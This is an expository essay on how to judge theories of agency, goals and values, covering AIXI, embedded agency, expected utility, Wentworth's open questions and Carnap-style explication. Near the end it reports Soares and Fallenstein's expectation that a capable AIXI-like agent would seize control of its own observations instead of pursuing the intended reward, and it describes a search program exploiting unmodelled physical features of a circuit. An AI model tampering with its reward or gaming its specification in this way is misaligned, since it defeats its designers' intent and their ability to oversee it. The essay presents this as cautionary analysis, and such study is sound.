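# How to judge whether a theory of agency, goals and values is complete and correct

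## Agent foundations and the question of when its theory is finished

Agent foundations is a field that tries to describe mathematically what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have goals and beliefs, and how agents reason and behave. In this field, an agent is any system that one can usefully describe as choosing actions, based on its beliefs, to bring about what it prefers. People are agents. Cats, companies and chess programs plausibly are too, while the status of bacteria is disputed. The field draws on economics, logic, probability theory and philosophy, and concern about artificial intelligence motivates much of its recent work. If engineers build very capable machines, it would help to know what goals those machines have, but goals are hard to measure without an exact definition of what a goal is.

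The cautious wording "usefully describe" has precedent. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories* (1994), started from the idea of an agent as something that "appears to be the subject of beliefs, desires, etc.", and noted that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such things intentional systems. Whether they actually have beliefs is a separate question. Agency also seems to come in degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on one scale and asks what exactly increases along it.

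A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about, and a belief is what it takes to be the case. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But even a drone with a harmless goal will leave the pizza on a highway if its map wrongly marks the highway as the delivery address. The map is part of the drone's world model, which is whatever in an agent represents how its surroundings behave and respond to its actions. Levine's formal version describes what the agent would observe in each state of the world and how each action changes that state, and either description can be wrong.

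Utilities are numbers that represent how much an agent prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. If she takes it, she will be dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has a utility of 5. If she leaves it, she will be wet if it rains, which has a utility of 0, or dry and unencumbered if it doesn't, which has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

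Now suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2, and staying dry without it 8. The order of the outcomes hasn't changed, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Utilities therefore carry more information than a ranking, because the relative sizes of the gaps between them also matter. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any choice.

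Unlike the walker, who already knows what her options lead to and how likely rain is, AIXI starts out knowing almost nothing. AIXI is the ideal agent described in Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). It acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again, over a fixed lifetime. Its hypotheses about its world are all the computer programs that could be producing what it observes. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler worlds count for more. A known weakness is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with what it has seen. At each step, it averages over the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life. No real machine could do this, and Hutter grants that AIXI is more a formal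 definition than an algorithm. Even if a machine could run it, AIXI wouldn't be much use at first. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another, but adds that you wouldn't want to ride in a car it was driving, because agents that start with some knowledge of Earth do better on Earth.

Hutter calls this theory "sound and complete". By sound, he means that it contains no contradictions. By complete, he means that once you fix the possible actions and observations, the reference machine and the length of life, everything AIXI does follows. That is a real merit, but most people would also want a complete theory of agency to answer their questions about agents. John Wentworth, a researcher in the field, lists some of his in *The Plan*. Is the bacterium E. coli an agent, and if so, what are its world model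 and its utility function? Does a trained neural network contain smaller agents, and what do they want? Which parts of a given physical system are agents? The AIXI equation doesn't answer any of these questions.

### An agent inside its world

The best-known account of what such idealisations leave out is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which compares two players. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. *Embedded Agency* calls agents of this sort "dualistic", and its main example is AIXI. Emmy is playing real life, and she lacks most of Alexei's advantages.

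Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, so she has no screen or controller separating her from it, and her choice of action is one more fact about that world. Alexei can list every possible world and rule out those that contradict his observations, but Emmy is smaller than her world and can't fit even one fully accurate description of a world in her head. She can also alter herself, and wants some assurance that she will still want the same things afterwards. She consists of parts, made of the same material as everything around her. If she assigns one part to make money for a larger goal, that part may end up pursuing money at the expense of the goal.

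The first of these can go badly wrong even in a problem where the right answer is obvious. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If it finds a proof, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose such a proof existed. The agent would find it and take the five, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would guarantee that the statement is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true" can also prove the statement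 itself. The proof therefore exists, and given enough time to search, the agent takes the five. Alexei never meets this difficulty, because he does not need to prove theorems about his own choice.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that every theory idealises and that nobody meant to run AIXI. But they argue that Emmy's problems differ in kind from Alexei's, so a better approximation to Alexei's solution wouldn't solve them. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well also assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, which an agent smaller than its world can't rely on.

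Hutter has since moved partway toward their view. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" and examine the most obvious repair, making the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They prove that this version can fail to learn even a very simple world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. The proof needs a sequence of actions chosen to make the agent fail, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. They prefer a variant called reflective AIXI, in which the agent and the environments it considers use the same special source of answers (an "oracle"), so the agent is no longer more powerful in kind than what it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on the same device. But reflective AIXI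 still assumes unlimited computing power, so it does little to solve the problem that Emmy is smaller than the world she reasons about.

### Three things a theory of agency may offer

Whether any of this counts against AIXI depends on what AIXI is for. A theory of agency may be a normative account of how an ideal agent should choose, a descriptive account of how real systems behave, or a constructive account that helps someone build an agent. Researchers often conflate the three, partly because the same mathematics appears in all of them, but success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

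Expected utility is a good example of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets out two choices described by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between 1 million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of 5 million in the second, and each choice looks sensible on its own.

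No expected utility maximiser could make both choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of 1 million and 5 million. Preferring the certain million means that u(1) is greater than 0.1 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), so 0.11 × u(1) is greater than 0.1 × u(5). Preferring the chance of 5 million in the second case means that 0.1 × u(5) is greater than 0.11 × u(1), which contradicts this. Yet when Slovic and Tversky put the problem to 29 people in 1974, 17 of them made both choices.

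Leonard Savage, who had done as much as anyone to put expected utility on an axiomatic footing, also expressed the same pair of preferences when Allais questioned him at a symposium in Paris in 1952. On reflection, Savage decided that his preferences had been a mistake, much like holding two contradictory beliefs, and kept his axioms. He could give that reply because he was defending a norm. An economist who wants to forecast what people will buy can't answer the data by telling the buyers they were wrong. Expected utility has largely lost its standing as a description of human choice, but it still has wide support as a norm. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories, lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to that norm.

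Building an agent that performs well is likewise different from describing how people behave. The chess engines Stockfish and Leela play far better than people do, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that no version of either matched human players' moves more than 46 per cent of the time in its tests. Maia, a network trained on human games, scored above 52 per cent. Searching ahead through possible continuations is very important for strong play, but it made Maia worse at predicting human moves.

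*The Plan* makes a similar complaint about agent foundations itself. Much of the early work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, concerned agents that decide by proving theorems, like the one with the two banknotes. Wentworth thinks such agents are a reasonable choice for someone designing a machine with guarantees, but that nobody who wanted to understand a bacterium would choose them.

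### What a judge has to check

A formal theory can be consistent, fully specified and elegant without describing anything that exists. Proofs can't rule this out, because a proof shows only that the conclusion holds wherever the assumptions do, and the assumptions may hold nowhere. How much this should matter depends partly on whether the field is mathematics or science, and its members disagree about which it is. No candidate theory is generally accepted. Writing in September 2026, Levine still treats definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure whether an AI system has any as something for mathematicians to work towards.

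Anyone deciding whether a proposed theory has succeeded therefore needs checks, and it helps to make them in order, because a mistake in an early check makes the later ones unreliable. For example, there is little point in measuring how much of an agent E. coli is if the definition of "agent" is bad.

1. Settle what the theory is about and which questions it has to answer. Otherwise critics will fault a norm for its poor predictions, and admirers will credit a description with good advice.
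2. Examine the definitions. Does the formal "goal" still fit what people meant by the word, in awkward cases as well as easy ones?
3. Find out whether the theorems apply to anything real, which mostly means looking hard at their assumptions.
4. See whether the theory gives a workable way to measure how far a system is an agent.
5. Do the same for what the agent wants and what it believes.
6. Check whether the theory sorts systems into useful kinds, so that knowing which kind a thing belongs to tells you something new about it.
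7. Score the theory's predictions against data, and against what rival theories would have predicted.
8. Decide how far to trust it for agents that nobody can safely test beforehand. For many people in the field those are the agents that matter most, and good scores on thermostats and chess engines may not carry over to them.

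## Deciding what the theory is about and what it must answer

A wrong prediction counts against a theory in physics and a gap in the proof counts against a theorem, but it is less clear what should count against a theory of agency. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand something in the world, but they mostly work by proving theorems, and they disagree about whether their theories need experimental tests. Someone judging these theories has to first decide what should count against them, and then which questions a theory of agency should answer.

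### Whether the field needs experiments

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, thinks his work on agency needs no experiments. When people ask which ones he plans, it feels to him as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. His work differs from science, where researchers look for a theory that explains what they observe and trust it more when its predictions come true. It also differs from mathematics, where theorems follow from axioms that needn't describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical means. He thinks this can work because agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so he can study it without handling any particular agent.

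Chemists needed experiments, he says, because everyday experience fits many different theories of matter. But he has lived among agents for decades, and thinks he already has the facts he needs but doesn't yet understand them. He adds that the powerful agents he most wants to understand don't exist yet, and that today's AI models don't show the phenomenon he is after.

Altair takes as his model computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, without knowing anything about transistors. People did invent general-purpose programming languages before they built computers to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing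 before anyone had a quantum computer.

Altair also wrote that Alan Turing developed the theory in order to build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this. As dsj remembered Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, he wanted to solve the Entscheidungsproblem, a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and others later found his theory useful. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction makes computability a less encouraging precedent for a theory of agency, because Turing started with a precise question that a proof could settle, and nobody has yet stated a question like that about agency.

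An anonymous critic objected to any argument from success stories, because people hear about the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful but not about the rest. Most abstract mathematics will never have a practical use, and for every short, elegant set of rules that fits the world, infinitely many don't. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise.

Another commenter, aysja, answered with more successes, including Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate may be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested them and discarded bad ideas. A theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment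 has no way to find out that a theory is wrong for the problem.

They are partly talking about different stages of the work. aysja's examples show that people can find good concepts by thinking, but not that anyone should accept a concept before checking it. Altair doesn't claim otherwise. He told the critic that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality, that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more, so there isn't yet much for evidence to count against.

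Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which critics say can't be tested by experiment. String theorists study the very early universe and extremely small scales, and Showell thinks agent foundations researchers do something similar when they reason about idealised superintelligent systems. Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples, and Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on AIXI's embeddedness failures, offered one. He had predicted that large language models would approximate the universal distribution (the weighting of programs by length that AIXI starts from) reasonably well without extra training. Apparently they do, but Wyeth called the evidence "very loose", and it concerns how a system learns, which is only part of what a theory of agency must cover.

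If the theory is meant to make predictions about current systems, it is hard to see why Altair should dismiss those systems as evidence. The anonymous critic raised this objection. We can't study a superintelligence, but we can study the respects in which people and today's AI models do and don't behave like agents. If a theory explains nothing about people or today's models, the critic sees no reason to trust it for the first very powerful AIs, which may be just as messy inside.

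That seems a fair demand to make of a descriptive theory. Supporters of a normative theory can refuse it, as Savage did, but they can't then use the same theory to forecast what machines will do.

In a dialogue about how fields acquire their first shared framework, Altair thinks researchers accepted Turing's account of computation and Claude Shannon's theory of information because reading them cleared up a confusion. He expects agreement on agent foundations to come the same way. His collaborator Elizabeth asks whether reducing confusion is any use if it doesn't help to predict anything. Altair replies that it mostly makes research go faster, but admits that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. Someone judging a theory therefore can't rely on that feeling alone. In Turing's case, researchers could also check mathematicians' proofs of how the rival definitions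 related to his.

### Whether there is a middle position

Many people respond to this dispute by saying that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. A June 2026 piece argued that this request is meaningless. *Bunk in AF*, a follow-up, restates the conclusion that either agent foundations is possible as a non-empirical field, or it doesn't really exist.

Roughly, the argument is that if agency is like computation, its theory will end up as a self-contained body of concepts and proofs, and anyone who builds or observes agents will be applying the theory rather than improving it. If there is no such body, the word "agency" might refer to nothing definite, mix up several separate problems, or make sense only inside some larger theory. In any of those cases, experimenters should study whatever is left once the confusion is cleared up, and there is no field of agent foundations for them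 to ground in experiment.

The follow-up describes two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, who both accept that the field contains some bunk and that evidence would make some of it more valuable. Alice believes in the field. She expects bad attempts at this stage and would be happy for some of them to move out of the field and become empirical research. Bob thinks there is no field and wants to rescue its useful parts by making them empirical research too. They accept the same premises for opposite reasons, so their agreement reveals little about what either believes. This is a good reason to ask people who want "grounding" exactly what they would test.

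But the dichotomy applies at most to a finished theory. Knowing whether a future textbook will contain a self-contained theory of agency wouldn't tell anyone today which definitions should go in it. By Altair's own account, the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and Archimedes would have failed because he lacked the right experience. Evidence can help to choose the definitions even if the proofs that follow don't need any.

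A finished theory might also depend on facts about the world while still consisting largely of proofs. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post still under revision, gives a helpful example by separating four levels at which people define computation:

- what a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can and can't do;
- which problems belong to which complexity classes, which sort them by the time or memory they need;
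- what a computer can feasibly compute in our universe;
- what a particular physical computer does.

Mathematicians can work at the first two levels without observing the world. At the third they rely on the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which holds that a problem is tractable only if some procedure solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is a very general claim about our universe. A theory of agency could easily belong at this level too, for instance if its theorems depended on the physical resources that memory requires. Somebody would have to check such claims about the world, even if a defender of the dichotomy called them mere assumptions of the theorems, and this checking is much of what people mean when they ask for empirical grounding.

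Mateusz Bagiński, in another reply to Altair, suggested that the study of agency might turn out to resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. He mentioned Kleiber's law, which says that larger animals use less energy per kilogram of body mass. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the properties of networks that carry resources around the body. In that case, the theorists learned from observation what they needed to explain. Bagiński treats the shape of a future theory of agency as an open question, which seems wiser than assuming in advance that it will resemble computability theory or that there will be no theory at all.

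### Whether a compact theory exists

Even people who welcome experiments disagree about how simple the answer is likely to be. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 to describe a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. An object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and physicists can prove a lot about it from a few laws. Evolutionary fitness matters just as much to biologists, but they have no such formula for it, because an organism's fitness depends on almost everything about its body and surroundings. According to the page, people also disagree about what the dispute is, which is why "something like" was added to the name.

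An exchange that the anonymous critic quoted to Altair shows why this affects how people do research. A commenter called Villiam imagined two groups trying to explain how the planets move. One is sure there is a simple rule and guesses that planets move in circles. The other thinks nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group's guess is wrong, but Villiam expected its successors to find the answer, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe with mathematics. If the question were what makes people happy, or why some start-ups succeed, experimenters could make steady progress while theorists wrote ever more elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

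In a comment under Altair's post, Ngo said that he now endorses something very close to the view he once criticised, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't give his reasons, so the comment is only weak evidence that a compact theory exists.

AIXI's short equation doesn't settle whether a theory of people or bacteria could be as short, because they can't search through every possible program as AIXI does.

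Wyeth suspects they don't. In *We are confused about agency*, he examines a slogan popular among his colleagues and gives about 65 per cent odds that it is simply incorrect. Economics, statistics, game theory and several other fields already study agency, he says, and share powerful concepts such as probability. He compares agency to biological life. Living things share some general principles, such as evolution, and most carry genetic information as DNA. Thermodynamics limits what any of them can do. Yet they differ enormously and use many separate mechanisms, and Wyeth thinks agents are like this too. He thinks expected utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but he doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and memory.

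One commenter answered that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time in the same way, since those ideas appeared in many accurate equations, yet a much better theory had still to be found. On this view, expected utility maximisation is an established theory whose failures are clues to its replacement. Wyeth replied that Einstein had a specific puzzle to work on, the constant speed of light, and that little scientific progress outside physics consists of replacing one elegant theory with another.

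Another commenter pointed out that any comprehensive theory of bounded agency should turn into the theory of unbounded agency as the limits on the agent are relaxed. Wyeth accepted this but correctly noted that it doesn't show that a clean theory of bounded agency exists. We can still use the point to test a proposed theory. For example, a theory of agents with limited memory should give sensible results when the memory becomes unlimited.

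The most serious objection uses Wyeth's own comparison with biology to argue that complicated details don't rule out deep simplifications. Biologists before Darwin could also have said that life was intricate and varied, and that they already knew many useful things about it. Once they had Linnaeus's system for classifying species, they might have thought, wrongly, that they were no longer confused, when they had no idea of natural selection or of the networks through which genes regulate one another. The same commenter observed that a laptop's operating system is full of unavoidable detail about keyboards, screens and wifi, yet its designers organised it on principles that people can learn.

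Wyeth replied that he suspects the understanding of agency is already more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, though he isn't sure because he doesn't know enough of the history. Neither side can show that it is right until somebody finds the simpler theory or people have failed to find it for a very long time. If Wyeth is right, it would be unfair to reject a theory for lacking a single master equation, and several principles with known ranges of application might be as much as anyone can get. However, a theory of that sort might be of little help with an unfamiliar machine. Evolution and genetics explain a great deal about animals, but nobody can use them to work out the anatomy of an unknown species.

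### The questions a theory should answer

A theory of agency's coverage is the share of the questions it should answer that it does answer. AIXI is complete in Hutter's sense but answers very few of the questions Wentworth asks in *The Plan*. Those questions make a good starting list, partly because they are specific enough that someone could fail to answer them.

**Is E. coli an agent, and if so, what are its world model and its goal?** The bacterium swims towards food by checking whether conditions are getting better and changing direction more often when they aren't. A good answer would cover whether this makes it an agent, or how much of one, which chemicals inside the cell represent something outside it, what they represent, and what the goal is. Suppose a chemist adds a substance that sets off the cell's food sensors but has no nutritional value. Swimming towards it is a mistake if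 E. coli's goal is food, but a success if the goal is a strong signal from its sensors. A theory should give a reason to prefer one description, or explain why the choice makes no difference. Wentworth also leaves open that the cell has a kind of goal that no utility function describes, so an answer might have to explain what that kind of goal is.

**What type of thing are human values?** Wentworth borrows the word "type" from programming, where a function's type specifies its inputs and output. The walker's utility function in the umbrella example takes an outcome and returns a number. Human values might work like that, but it isn't obvious what the input should be. People care about trees and cars, not quantum fields, so the input may be the things in a person's own world model. But a world model can change. Someone who has spent her life trying to please God may stop believing in him,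 and a good answer would explain what happens to that value.

Engineers would face the same difficulty with a machine. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a 2014 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring a system by how much diamond there is after it has acted. They define diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the system's world model describes atoms, one can look for that arrangement. If it describes quantum physics instead, it is much harder to say which parts of the model are atoms. They call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a description of the world refers to.

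**When is one agent trying to help another?** The two may have completely different world models, so an answer can't just compare their beliefs. It should also distinguish helping from happening to want the same result. A shopkeeper and her landlord may both want the shop to survive, even though the landlord cares only about the rent. One promising sign of help is that the helper would act differently if the other agent wanted something else. But a manipulator's actions also depend on what people want, so a satisfactory definition would need to distinguish helping from manipulation too.

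**Which agents does a physical system contain, and what are they optimising for?** Wentworth wants a procedure that takes a description of any physical system and returns a list of the agents in it. For trained neural networks, he also wants to recover the objective the network has learned and compare it with the one its designers trained it on. The procedure must be able to return an empty list, because someone inspecting a neural network may need to know whether it contains any agents at all.

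A commenter on *We are confused about agency* asked whether anyone can show on theoretical grounds that physics itself isn't an agent. Physicists can describe a thrown ball as taking the path that minimises a quantity called the action (strictly, small changes to the path barely affect the action), which sounds a lot like optimising. A theory of agency that counts every thrown ball as an agent with a goal doesn't explain much about people.

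Asked in the same discussion to classify some awkward cases "for fun", Wyeth said that a dog, an ant swarm, Amazon and a rocket that steers itself using a standard estimation method are agents. He said evolution by natural selection is not, was undecided about a thermostat, and thought that describing the United Kingdom as an agent is sometimes useful and sometimes not. He doesn't think a sharp definition lies behind these verdicts, because he sees agents as a cluster of similar things with fuzzy edges. A theory doesn't have to agree with him about every case, but it needs an excellent explanation if it says a dog is not an agent.

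Wentworth complains that the existing answers seem unlikely to generalise. For example, an approximation may work for one class of neural networks but not for bacteria, and perhaps not for the next design of neural network. He contrasts this with putting a satellite into orbit, where engineers know which approximations are safe and what they can ignore, and expect that knowledge to apply to the next launch. A theory's coverage should therefore include only answers that follow from the same definitions. A theory that uses unrelated definitions of "goal" for bacteria and for people answers two smaller questions instead of the general one.

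It would be a mistake to score a theory by the percentage of these questions it answers, because the questions overlap and the list suits descriptive theories better than others. For example, a procedure that found the agents in any physical system would also deal with E. coli and neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein were more interested in building reliable agents, so they asked how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should choose, how it should reason when it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, and how it can reason about an agent more intelligent than itself. Another commenter on Wyeth's post suggested a reasonable standard for a constructive theory, which is that it should let people design agents the way nuclear engineers design power plants, knowing how much energy and radiation a plant will produce and how it might fail.

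A theory may also reject a question. For example, there may be no fact about whether E. coli is an agent, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Rejecting the question can count as an answer if the theory explains why the question is badly posed and supplies a better one. If the theory merely leaves bacteria out, it covers less.

### What unlimited computing power would settle

Some problems are unsolved only because they are hard to compute, while others are too unclear for any computer to help. We can often tell which kind a problem is by asking whether we could write a program that solves it if we had a computer with unlimited power. If we couldn't, we don't yet know what the problem is.

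Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the idea with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He compared it to Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the last. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if one player's did, the opponent's wouldn't. Poe concluded that no machine could play chess, so a mind must be directing the pieces. The Turk did hide a human player, but Poe was wrong that a machine couldn't play chess.

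In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal way for a machine to choose a chess move. The machine draws a branch for every legal move from the current position, then a branch for every possible reply, and continues until every line of play has ended. It marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss. Then it works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the branch that is best for them, until every available move has a value, and it plays the move with the highest value. The full tree is far too large to build, but Shannon had explained what a chess program should approximate.

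Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, states the test more directly in *Mechanical Turk (example)*: someone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less. A related article, *unbounded analysis*, applies this to AI and concludes that nobody knows how to write a "nice AI" program even for an impossibly large computer. It also uses chess to explain why theorists might start with such an unrealistic machine. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was far more complicated than Shannon's ideal program, and its code would not have helped Poe see his mistake.

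When this test is applied to agency, it makes more sense to give the unlimited computing power to whoever is studying Emmy than to Emmy herself. Giving it to her would only assume away one of her problems, that she is smaller than her world. In *The Plan*, Wentworth imagines having an atomically precise scan of a person's brain, body and immediate surroundings, along with unlimited computing power, and asks for a calculation of what that person wants. With such a computer, one could also simulate E. coli atom by atom and predict every movement without deciding whether it is an agent. In both cases, the researcher still needs a definition of what to look for.

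A theory can pass the test and still leave most of the work undone. Deep Blue's victory came forty-seven years after Shannon's paper, even though chess is a small problem with fixed rules. The gap between an ideal solution and a practical one may matter even more for descriptive theories. A bacterium's limits might explain most of its behaviour, so an ideal solution that ignores them may describe nothing the bacterium does.

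A theory can also completely solve the wrong problem. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a full statement of the problem of intelligence must specify which worlds are possible, how much weight each one gets, and how to score an agent in them. Ray Solomonoff specified all three in 1964 for a predictor that stands outside its world. The predictor weights possible worlds as AIXI does and is scored on how well it predicts the next observation. An embedded agent must limit itself to worlds that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to identify or weight those worlds. AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's problem, but its reward depends only on what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein therefore expect that a very capable agent of this kind would seize control of its observations instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

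Nobody can write down every rule of the world the way chess players can write down the rules of chess. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant wouldn't have included those computers. Even with unlimited computing power, an exact solution for that simulated board would not have revealed what the program did on the real one.

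## Checking whether the definitions are the right ones

A definition can be exact and still describe the wrong thing. Mathematicians can check what follows from a definition of "goal", but they can't straightforwardly prove that it fits what people meant by the word, because that meaning wasn't exact. Judging the definition therefore also requires other kinds of evidence.

### Carnap's four criteria

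The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes the first step as giving examples and informal explanations that settle which uses of the word matter. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for instance, covers "true" as applied to sentences, but not as used in "a true friend".

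Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria, all of them matters of degree.

- **Similarity:** it should still do the job of the old concept in the uses that matter.
- **Exactness:** where possible, it should belong to a clear and precise language, such as a branch of mathematics.
- **Fruitfulness:** people should be able to use it to state laws, prove theorems or connect the subject to theories that already work.
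- **Simplicity:** if several candidates do equally well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

A new concept doesn't have to cover exactly the same things as the old one. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a concept of fish that excludes whales is more useful to them. A theory of agency can likewise imply that a thermostat is an agent, or that a company isn't, but its proponents should be able to say what the new boundary is useful for.

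Sometimes one word needs two definitions. Carnap's example is "confirmation". Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap noticed that evidence can confirm a hypothesis in two senses, by making it probable or by making it more probable than it was before. A positive test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1 to 15 per cent confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Some of Hempel's assumptions are about one sense and some are about the other, so the paradox comes from mixing them up.

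"Goal" may be ambiguous in the same way. The goal of E. coli's swimming might mean the effect that led natural selection to favour it, or what the cell's machinery steers towards. A theory could define both senses, as long as it also explained how they are related.

On Carnap's approach, no explicatum is simply correct, though some serve a given purpose better than others. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so it doesn't matter if they disappear. This reply works well for Hempel's paradox, but less well for someone who wants to know what an AI system is trying to do, because an exact answer about something else leaves her question unanswered. For this purpose, similarity to the ordinary concept matters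 more than the example of the whales suggests.

### How computation got its definition

Altair uses computability theory as a model for agent foundations, and that theory rests on what may be the most successful explication ever. The informal concept was the effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes this as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps and without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example.

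Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula in a standard system of logic is provable. Anyone who found such a method could have just presented it, but to prove that none exists, logicians first had to say exactly what counts as an effective method.

By 1936, mathematicians had three candidate definitions of what it means for a function to be calculable. Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand had defined the recursive functions, which can be calculated from systems of equations. Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene had defined another class using the lambda calculus, a notation for calculating by repeated substitution. Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. These definitions look very different, but Church and Kleene proved that the first two define the same functions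 of positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as the lambda calculus.

This agreement made it unlikely that the definition was an artifact of one notation, but all three definitions could have left out the same kind of method. Church reported in 1935 that Gödel found Church's proposal to use the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Kleene later recalled that Gödel seemed to accept the claim only after seeing Turing's version.

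Turing also analysed what a person does when she computes. He assumed that she can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol, see only a limited number of squares at once, shift her attention only a limited distance at each step, and change only one square at a time. What she does next depends only on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing argued that a machine could do the work of anyone who fits this description. So a critic who thinks that there is an effective method no Turing machine can carry out should be able to say which assumption the method breaks. Conversely, a person can compute anything a Turing machine can by following its table of rules by hand.

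More evidence has accumulated since. Turing machines can compute every function with an effective method that researchers have investigated. Every known way of building new effective methods out of old ones has a counterpart for Turing machines. Later exact definitions, such as those based on register machines and Markov algorithms, have all picked out the same functions. In 1946, Gödel said that computability was so important largely because its definition didn't depend on the formalism chosen.

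People still call the Church–Turing thesis a thesis because it equates an informal concept with a formal one. Emil Post called it a working hypothesis and complained that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Turing thought all arguments for it were ultimately appeals to intuition. He wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

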